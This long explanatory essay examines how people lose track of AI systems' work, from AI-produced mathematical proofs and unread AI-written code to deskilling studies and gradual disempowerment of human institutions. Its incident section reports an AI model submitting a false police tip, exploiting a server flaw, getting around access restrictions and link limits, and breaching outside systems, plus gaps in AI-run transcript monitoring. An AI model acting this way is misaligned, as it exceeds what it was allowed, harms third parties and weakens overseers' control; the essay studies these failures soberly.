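The angriest dispute has been about fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) records that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about the progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem hours before OpenAI's announcement on 8 September. They had built on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker is angry that OpenAI may have acted unethically in overtaking a rival team, though he says he doesn't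 know enough to take sides. He also complains that much of the news coverage left out Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. According to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result in November that needs no outside force. It came out on the same day as the Riemann proof and got little attention.

Credit also affects how quickly people understand new proofs, because universities hire and promote people for what they publish. A guide to a machine's proof contains no new theorem, so its author may get little credit for months of work. *An Exposition of OpenAI's Planar Hot Spots Theorem* (2026) explains another of the company's proofs in detail and attributes the theorem and the main arguments to OpenAI. Its author doesn't intend to submit it to a journal.

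Even for people who do publish, a paper may count for less. Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, sees a consensus forming that journals should judge a paper by its mathematics, regardless of how much of it AI produced. Hiring committees have long treated papers in good journals as evidence of ability, but if journals no longer consider who did the work, someone else will have to establish that.

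Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. Under this rule, a proof that no one can explain would be incomplete even if a computer had checked it. Weinreich would go further and replace authorship with co-ownership. Journals would examine mathematicians on a paper, and anyone who showed complete command of it could become a co-owner, even years after publication. This would reward the scarce work of understanding, but it would be very slow, since Weinreich thinks explaining one paper in full can take an entire graduate course.

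The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance. *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, reports that the institute won't accept a computer's verification alone, because mathematicians must also understand the proof.

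### What mathematicians say they have lost

In a statement that Smith quotes, Tsimerman says he does mathematics largely because he enjoys it and is good at it, and he lists the pleasures of resolving confusions and "grappling with problems". He thinks many people might not want to do mathematics any more if those pleasures disappear. He stopped taking graduate students because he couldn't see how to promise them a research career, and after winning the Fields Medal he took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

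Gowers's group in Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. Language models now prove such theorems without insights from that work, so the group has lost one of its main motives. Gowers still finds the question of how people prove theorems interesting, so he still has a purpose, but he can no longer make much of the contribution he hoped to make. Lee Sedol described a similar change in Go, where programs took over the discovery of new ideas.

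Others describe grief. Kirwin Hampshire, whom Smith also quotes, writes of a "profound spiritual crisis" and says he can't separate learning mathematics from discovery. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares losing the hypothesis as an open problem to waking up and finding that a mountain outside the bedroom window has vanished. Baker's colleague Josephine Yu used to feel, when she read a paper, that her brain was in touch with the brain that had thought of the ideas. She doesn't get the same joy from a machine's proof, and says AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation", because students need time and space to struggle.

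Students and researchers without permanent jobs have the most to lose. Baker, whose career is secure, calls AI a fantastic tool and uses it to prove theorems and understand new ideas, but says that younger colleagues are understandably "freaking out". Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student, has urged mathematicians to stop working with AI companies. More than a hundred mathematicians founded the Association for Human Mathematics in September, and it had about 700 members by the end of the month. Weinreich, whose essay helped lead to the association's founding, wants departments to reserve some posts for people who avoid AI.

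These accounts come from people who chose to write in public, and the most distressed may be the most likely to do so. No survey of the profession shows how common such feelings are. Still, although the writers have very different views of AI and some use it every day, they largely agree that they miss finding things out themselves and belonging to a long human conversation, and few mention money.

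### Paying people to understand

Noah Smith thinks mathematicians will keep their jobs. He estimates that academic mathematicians in the United States together earn at most $4 billion to $5 billion a year, about what Americans spend on bowling alleys. Most of their research has no practical use now, so he concludes that society already pays them because it values human understanding of mathematics. A country made richer by AI could easily keep paying for "professional math-understanders". People who love solving problems unaided could do it as a sport.

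Low cost makes this possible but doesn't make it likely, since governments cut small budgets too. Baker's less flattering explanation is that universities employ so many mathematicians because many undergraduates take mathematics classes. If he is right, their jobs depend more on whether students still want human teachers than on whether taxpayers value understanding. Weinreich expects politicians to ask why they should fund mathematicians whom research no longer requires.

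Smith accepts that mathematicians would lose the chance to be heroes, people without whom a discovery would not have happened. He adds that lorry drivers and financial advisers never had that chance and find meaning in family, friends and hobbies. A reader replied with a story about his own father, an office worker whom local birdwatchers revered because he could identify any bird by its song. Phone apps can now do that. The reader's point was that ordinary people also depend on being unusually good at something, even if only their neighbours know about it.

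A professional understander who grasps the Riemann proof well enough to explain why the chain of theta lifts works could still give other mathematicians an idea they can't get from 17 million lines of code. That contribution lasts only while people explain proofs better than AI does, and several of the first guides to the autumn's proofs were already written with AI's help.

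## How people lose track of what AI systems do

Mathematicians at least know which of the new proofs they haven't understood, but people in most other fields have no list of what they haven't understood. There are four reasons people can lose track of what AI systems produce and do, and all four could apply to Dorota's interpreting service at the refugee clinic.

| Cause | How it could happen at the clinic | What might help |
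|---|---|---|
| Volume | The AI system interprets 500 conversations a day, and Dorota has time to check 20 | More people to check |
| Speed | A doctor gives an injection before she can correct a wrong word | A pause before anyone acts |
| Opacity | However long she studies the system, she can't follow why it chose "burning" over "stabbing" | An explanation that a person can grasp |
| Delegation | After five years without interpreting, she no longer hears the mistakes | Regular practice |

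The causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. Hiring a second checker won't help much if neither checker can hear the mistakes.

### More output than people can read

Suppose AI systems produce work at a rate A, and people can read and understand it at a slower rate B. After a time t,

backlog = (A − B) × t

share understood = B / A

The clinic has 500 conversations a day (A), and Dorota can understand 20 of them (B). After a five-day week, the backlog is 2,400 conversations and she has understood 4% of the total. A second checker would raise the share to 8%, but it would fall back to 4% if the clinic then doubled its number of patients. The share doesn't depend on the time t, so waiting doesn't improve it. The backlog that Tao fears between generating a proof, the first of his five stages, and the later stages grows in the same way.

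Programmers already face this problem. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers still had to approve the code. Google probably uses AI more than most companies. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated, on average, that AI had generated or significantly helped with 42% of their code in 2025.

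A June 2026 column on the Chinese site DoNews describes a financial technology firm whose output rose from 25,000 lines of code a month to 250,000 after it adopted AI coding tools. Within a few months, over a million lines were waiting for review. If the firm's engineers could still review only 25,000 lines a month, the backlog would grow by 225,000 lines a month and pass a million after about four and a half months, and the engineers would have understood 10% of the new code. That review rate is a guess, but the resulting backlog fits the column's account.

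The column also estimates that AI can write 1,000 lines in five minutes and that a person needs 40 minutes to review them. At those rates, one AI system running for an eight-hour day would keep one reviewer busy for eight working days.

Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request" (PR), which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. Nijat's *PR Review Time Is Up 441%* summarises data from the tools of 22,000 developers. Median review time rose by 441%, and the average change grew by 51%. The number of changes accepted without review rose by 31%, because reviewers couldn't keep up. A team can shorten its review queue by accepting code nobody has read, so a short queue doesn't prove that people understand the program.

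Many teams also use AI to review code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so profits if companies worry about review, but the data from developers' tools also show reviewers falling behind.

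An AI reviewer can help a team catch more mistakes without raising B, because B measures what people understand. It may even lower B. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* passes on anecdotes about developers who approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments. If the same model wrote the code, it may also miss in review the mistakes it missed while writing.

The view of the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is roughly that nobody needs to understand all the code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Claude writes about 90% of the tool's code, and nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of how it fits together.

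Even when people wrote large programs, usually no one person understood the whole of one, but as with the longest human proofs, somebody had usually understood each part. If nobody reads AI-written code, there may be parts that nobody has ever understood. Tests can still show that the program works in the cases someone thought to test. That may be enough for a photo app, but it is less reassuring for a program that controls a patient's insulin.

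### A false police tip

People can also fail to notice what an AI system has done. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

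Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic traced most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

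Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact in the real world. That seems fair for the police tip, which had little impact partly by luck, because a spam filter stopped it. Neither the company nor the police noticed the tip for weeks, probably because the submitted form was one action among an enormous number and nobody was looking at it. Anyone who had looked would have understood the form in seconds, so opacity can't explain the delay.

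Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. The search missed some transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering records to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth case, from January, among them.

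Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. One person reading a transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read the whole collection, and 77 years for the flagged part alone.

The wider search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but a scan that recognises known cases may still miss one of a new kind. People would learn about that case only if someone happened to look in the right place, as Anthropic's staff did in August, or if somebody outside the company complained.

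### Events that finish before people can react

A stock market crash in 2010 shows what can happen when computers react to each other faster than people can follow. At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

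High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts, and their computers soon began trading them with each other. This raised trading volume, which made the investor's program sell faster, even though the extra trades didn't mean that more people wanted to buy. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, the high-speed firms traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200, and prices collapsed.

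At 2:45:28 the exchange's own system halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Meanwhile, the disorder had spread to individual shares, some of which traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and regained most of the loss within minutes.

Nobody could have studied the market and chosen a sensible response in those 14 seconds. The pause worked because people had designed it in advance and left a computer to trigger it. Regulators later extended automatic pauses to individual shares. US regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the crash. In 2015, prosecutors charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it through orders he meant to cancel. Researchers still disagree about how much his orders contributed.

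The trading programs followed fairly simple rules, so people can lose track of a fast system even when each step is easy to understand. AI systems bring the same speed to work that used to depend on human judgment. InfoQ reports that one proposed change to Claude Code went through more than fifty rounds of review in a single night. A human team doing five rounds a day would have needed two working weeks.

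This was much less dangerous than the crash, because a person could still reject the change in the morning. But that person would have to read fifty rounds of comments and corrections or trust the outcome. When an action can wait for approval, the main problem with high speed is how much people have to review. Some actions, such as a sale, an injection or a tip sent to the police, can't be undone. For these, people have to decide beforehand what the system may do and when it must stop, which they can do only for dangers they have thought of.

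### Steps that people can't grasp

Sometimes people couldn't fully understand a process even with more time. Paul Humphreys (2009) gives the standard philosophical account of this problem in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. He calls a process "epistemically opaque" to someone at a given time if they don't then know everything about it that bears on whether to accept its result. It is "essentially" opaque to them if their nature prevents them from ever knowing all of this.

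On this definition, opacity depends on who is looking and when. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was opaque to nearly everyone on the day Alpöge released it, and less so once Liu wrote it out. Opacity also depends on which steps matter. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to count.

Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque, because their calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. He therefore counts speed and volume as sources of opacity, even though a person given enough centuries could check every sum in a weather simulation.

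But the reader might still not understand the weather. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody would know how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. Similarly, a language model's engineers can print out every number it uses to choose a word and still not know why it chose "burning".

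People can know that a result is right without understanding why. Suppose the hospital compares the AI system with expert interpreters on 10,000 recorded sentences, and the system gets 9,900 right. The hospital now knows that the system is 99% accurate on sentences like these, but not which patients will get a mistranslated sentence. If Dorota found that the system confuses two similar words in one dialect, she could warn the doctors about patients from that region, including patients unlike any in the test.

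For many purposes, knowing that something works is enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Humphreys acknowledges that philosophers have long disputed whether scientists must know how an instrument works before they can trust its readings. A track record is good evidence as long as conditions stay the same. When the patients, the task or the system itself changes, people need some idea of why it worked to judge whether it still will.

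Humphreys's definition is also very demanding, because hardly anyone knows everything relevant about how their phone works. The cases are serious when nobody understands even the separate parts, or can predict when the system will fail.

Even then, the opacity may not last. Humphreys accepts that a simulation would stop being opaque if mathematicians found an exact solution to its equations. An AI system's choice of a word could similarly have a simple explanation that nobody has found yet. So when people call a system opaque, it is often hard to tell whether they mean that human minds can't understand its workings or only that nobody has worked them out yet.

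### Losing the skill to judge

Dorota can hear a mistranslation because she spent years interpreting. If people let AI do this kind of work from the start, they may never learn to recognise its mistakes. Shen and Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once.

The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the library. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the full correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the group with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise AI.

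The AI assistant didn't clearly save time, partly because some programmers spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions. But it did help people finish, as everyone who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | Programmers | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
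|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 |

Programmers without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, so those who used the assistant to understand the library did about as well. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so those who handed over all the code may have cared less about learning from the start. Random assignment supports only the overall gap between people with and without AI.

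Anthropic sells a coding assistant, and Tamkin works there, so the company had little commercial reason to want this result. But the experiment lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. Newer agents need fewer questions from the programmer, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to reduce learning more. In one of their failed trial runs, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, which suggests how hard it can be to avoid such tools.

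People who already have a skill might lose it. Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to help find them. The centres still did some colonoscopies without AI, so the researchers could compare doctors' unaided work before and after the change.

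Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopy patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, notes that the doctors were experienced, so a failure to learn the skill doesn't explain the drop.

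The study didn't randomise the introduction of AI, so the periods before and after it may have differed in other ways. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Research by Okumura and colleagues points in the opposite direction, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a journal comment on it, calls the result reassuring. The Polish figures are a good reason to watch for lost skills, but they don't establish that doctors who use AI generally lose them.

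Patients may not mind if their doctor gets worse at working alone, as long as the AI is always available and finds more adenomas than the doctor used to. The lost skill matters when the system is unavailable, or when it misses something and the doctor is supposed to notice.

In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the evidence on AI in education and found 52 papers that could reliably test cause and effect. Students were more likely to learn when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it do their work, though neither use consistently improved learning.

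One of the studies compared two kinds of problem on an online mathematics platform. Students could easily paste the written problems into a chatbot, but not the problems that involved graphs. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising the written problems than the graph problems. They also did worse on written problems, relative to graph problems, in supervised tests where cheating was harder. A general decline in students' effort or ability can't easily explain these differences, because it would have affected both kinds of problem.

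Trials with a total of 1,222 participants also found that AI improved people's work while they had it and harmed their later work without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. But the same paper describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI. The gain came mainly from people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, and most of it remained a week later.

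The studies fairly consistently link asking for explanations with learning more, but in most of them participants chose what to ask, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener students who would have learned more anyway. Walker and colleagues also found no evidence on whether learning gains last long term. An experiment of a few hours or weeks can't show what happens to someone who leaves a task to AI for ten years.

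### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

If AI can explain what people already know, it might also teach them things that no person knows. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) tested this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person.

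AlphaZero represents a chess position internally as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept, such as a particular kind of plan, corresponds to a direction among those numbers, which they could write as another list, v. For each concept, they looked for the v that

minimises |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

while still marking out the positions or sequences of moves in which the concept appears. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the numbers to zero, which strips out whatever the concept doesn't need.

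They then discarded most of the concepts they found. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another AI program could learn it and play better as a result. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles.

In one of these positions, most strong players would continue their attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to its first row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions, first tried to solve puzzles alone. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of each concept, but nobody explained the plans to them in words. Afterwards, all four chose AlphaZero's moves more often, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them.

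This is good evidence that people can learn some superhuman knowledge. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge they could learn, because Schut and colleagues selected concepts that looked teachable. Their method also misses any concept that doesn't correspond to a simple direction. The study had only four players and compared each with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or easier puzzles.

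Chess also suits this kind of teaching unusually well. The grandmasters could trust AlphaZero's moves because they win games and anyone can check them against other programs. Mathematics has a similar advantage, because Lean can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone spends months studying it. A doctor can often check an AI system's diagnosis against a later biopsy. But if a system recommends a change to a country's pension rules, the effects may take decades to appear and be hard to separate from those of other causes. People who studied the system's reasoning couldn't easily tell whether they were learning something new or picking up a mistake.

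The grandmasters were also exceptional pupils. They could infer a plan from a few examples because they had spent decades learning chess, much of it by struggling with positions themselves. If people stop acquiring that kind of expertise because AI does the work, fewer will be able to learn what AI discovers.

Teaching also does little to help people keep up with the volume of AI work, because they can think and learn only so fast. In the formula, teaching raises B while AI systems keep raising A. If the clinic's system taught Dorota to recognise a pattern in how patients from one region describe pain, she could check their conversations better and perhaps faster. Even if she doubled her pace to 40 conversations a day, she would still leave 460 unchecked.

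## Whether people can steer institutions they do not understand

Dorota can't check most of the AI system's interpreting, but the clinic could still stop using it if enough patients complained. People have this kind of control over many things they don't understand. They can vote out a government, leave an employer or stop buying a product. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this control too, even if no machine rebels and nobody plans it. The title refers to the slow loss of human influence over institutions as they come to depend less on human labour and judgment.

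### Why institutions have served people

Economies, states and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the main reason is that these institutions need people. Even a dictator who cares nothing for his subjects needs some of them to be fit for work, and needs soldiers who will obey him. Democracies extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing recruits.

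| System | What it has needed from people | How AI could replace them | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour, and wages for people to spend | AI does the work and makes more of the spending decisions | Strikes and boycotts have less effect |
| State | Taxes, soldiers, police and officials | AI companies pay the taxes, and machines do the policing and paperwork | Nobody in uniform can refuse an order |
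| Culture | People to create ideas and pass them on | AI writes and recommends most of what people read and watch | Ideas that ruin their followers can keep spreading |

Everyone has reasons to delegate. Suppose the refugee clinic is competing with another clinic for a city contract. At Dorota's pace, checking all 500 conversations a day would take 25 people. If the other clinic checks none, it can bid much less, and the city may not notice any difference in quality. Choosing the lower bid is reasonable, because the city can then treat more refugees on the same budget. Governments face similar pressure from rival states, especially in defence.

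Machines could come to govern people without anyone wanting them to. In November 2026, after Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions, Amodei said it was absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, distinguishes whether machines should govern people from whether people should let machines do more of their work, analysis and decision-making. Kulveit and colleagues think that letting machines do more of these things could lead to machines governing people. Anthropic already delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, and its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

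A healthy institution can correct a failing one, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the failing institution can also influence the healthy one. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Corrections can also create new dependence. If people lose their wages to AI and the government sends everyone a monthly payment, they are safer from the market but depend on a government that needs them less than before.

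In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay prosperous but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems put these to more profitable uses. The worse outcome is much more speculative, since governments would have to fail to protect people's most basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people would be permanently disempowered only if they had also lost every realistic way to regain their influence. Elections could continue throughout, so voting wouldn't show that people still had any influence.

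### States that live on oil

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending. If a quarter of workers stopped working for a year and those taxes fell in proportion, the government would lose $20 billion. Now suppose AI does most of the work. Taxes on wages and spending bring in $5 billion, and five AI companies of equal size pay the other $95 billion. The same strike would cost the government $1.25 billion, but it would lose $19 billion if one company moved abroad. Ministers would still need votes, but between elections they would have far more reason to please the companies than the workers.

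Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. The comparison comes from political theory, and the statistical evidence is less clear-cut. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their governments kept taxes low, bought support and spent heavily on security forces.

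Oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over time, some of them back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the data and found that oil began to hold back democracy only around the 1980s, after many governments had taken control of the industry from foreign companies. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on who receives the money.

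Some experimental evidence also suggests that taxation makes people watch their government. In an Indonesian district, Laura Paler (2013) led some people to think of the local government's money as coming from taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. The people who thought about taxes were more willing to monitor the government. The intervention was brief and limited to one district, but differences between countries can't explain the result.

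Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it has remained one. It also kept taxing its citizens heavily, so it never became a pure rentier state. Venezuela was a democracy for decades while it lived largely on oil, but it later stopped being one. These cases suggest that oil money endangers democracy mainly where institutions are weak or citizens pay little tax.

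A state that depended on AI revenue would differ from an oil state in two ways. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, but Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state that doesn't, so the comparison may understate the danger. Unlike oil, though, an AI company might leave the country, so the government might be less free to do as it liked than an oil monarchy, although it would answer to the companies instead of its citizens.

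Giving every citizen shares in the AI companies would help with this. But Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that owners can lose power when an economy changes quickly, as the English landed aristocracy did during the industrial revolution.

### Relying on experts and voting them out

Most people can't explain how a plane stays in the air or how a central bank sets interest rates, yet they rely on both. Relying on AI would be different because an AI system, though it may give better advice than human experts, doesn't have to live under the laws it drafts. Human experts live with many of the consequences of their advice. A pilot is on the plane too, and a central banker has a mortgage and neighbours affected by interest rates. Human experts can also refuse to take part in something they think is wrong.

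A related objection is that elections and courts have never required people to understand everything. They need people to trust them enough to accept the results, and they need the power to remove officials or overturn decisions. Australia's "robodebt" scheme shows how this can work. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated system to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. A woman who earned $26,000 in six months and then lost her job would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing and was entitled to benefits.

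People who received these bills could tell something was wrong without reading the program's code. They complained, and lawyers and journalists took up their cases. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful, and in 2020 it announced it would repay A$721 million to about 373,000 people.

So people can correct a machine's decisions without understanding the machine. But the correction took about four years, and the mistake was simple arithmetic that the victims could check against their own payslips. If the system had cut benefits because of a pattern among thousands of variables, the victims would have found it much harder to show which cuts were wrong.

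Elections have a similar weakness, because voters judge results they can see, and they can't see damage that was prevented. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after natural disasters but not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation prevented an estimated $15 of later damage. Voters are therefore more likely to dismiss a government whose AI system loses people's pension payments than one whose AI system slowly makes the pension fund insolvent.

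The objection therefore refutes the idea that citizens must understand everything, but it doesn't resolve the worry about dependence. A government can ignore a court ruling or postpone an election, and one thing that has stopped governments from doing so is the risk that soldiers, officials and taxpayers would stop cooperating.

### AI advisers

If people can't follow what institutions do, AI might explain it to them. Dorota could ask her own AI adviser how a 3,000-page pension law would affect her, then ask a second adviser, from a different company, to look for mistakes in the answer. She might then understand the law better than most citizens understand any law today. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would act for people in negotiations too fast or complex for them to follow.

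How much this would help depends on whether the advisers are loyal and independent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort people's beliefs, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but even that low rate means many cases when over a billion people use AI. People also tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, so training advisers to please users would not necessarily make them safer.

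The same paper describes how advice could contribute to gradual disempowerment. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects their human members' values less well. These teams would then do a growing share of important work, and each would have a good commercial reason to keep working the same way.

Even a perfect adviser could only tell Dorota exactly how the pension law would harm her. If the government doesn't need her taxes, work or cooperation, it loses little by ignoring her. Advisers could give citizens back some influence by helping them organise and vote together. Without that, advisers would mainly help people understand decisions they couldn't change.

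### Whether society would change slowly enough

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

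Suppose that finding a promising drug takes four years and testing it on patients takes seven. If AI cuts the search to a month but testing takes as long as before, patients still wait just over seven years. Governments are also slowed by hearings, appeals, procurement rules and negotiations with unions. If these delays persist, people would have years to notice that they were losing influence and do something about it.

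They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This result supports their view for now, but newer models may do better, and they plan to repeat the test.

A slower pace makes gradual disempowerment easier to stop but is no reason to think it won't happen, since Kulveit and colleagues never assumed it would be fast. Many bottlenecks exist because a person has to read something and agree to it, so removing them makes an institution faster but can also take away that person's influence over it. Kapoor and colleagues, who want to speed up drug testing and object to bans on AI legal advice, could correctly reply that a regulator can have better tools and still make the decision. But Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition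 to push institutions to go further and do without the regulator.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost their influence. People who were losing their jobs and their say would probably resist long before they became powerless. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI could help a state predict and suppress unrest. This is a serious danger in a dictatorship that already watches its citizens closely. In a democracy, much depends on timing, because most police officers would still be human when the protests began.

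### Slowing AI down

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest tracking it, for example by measuring AI's share of the economy and how complicated laws have become. They also suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because people will try harder to get around a rule the more they lose by following it.

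A more direct way to give people time is to slow the technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but thinks companies need to slow down enough to get through the next stage safely. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. This wait could lengthen over time. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

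The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much difference these measures would make. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the following medians.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| A 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps to it as AI speeds up | AI research is fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
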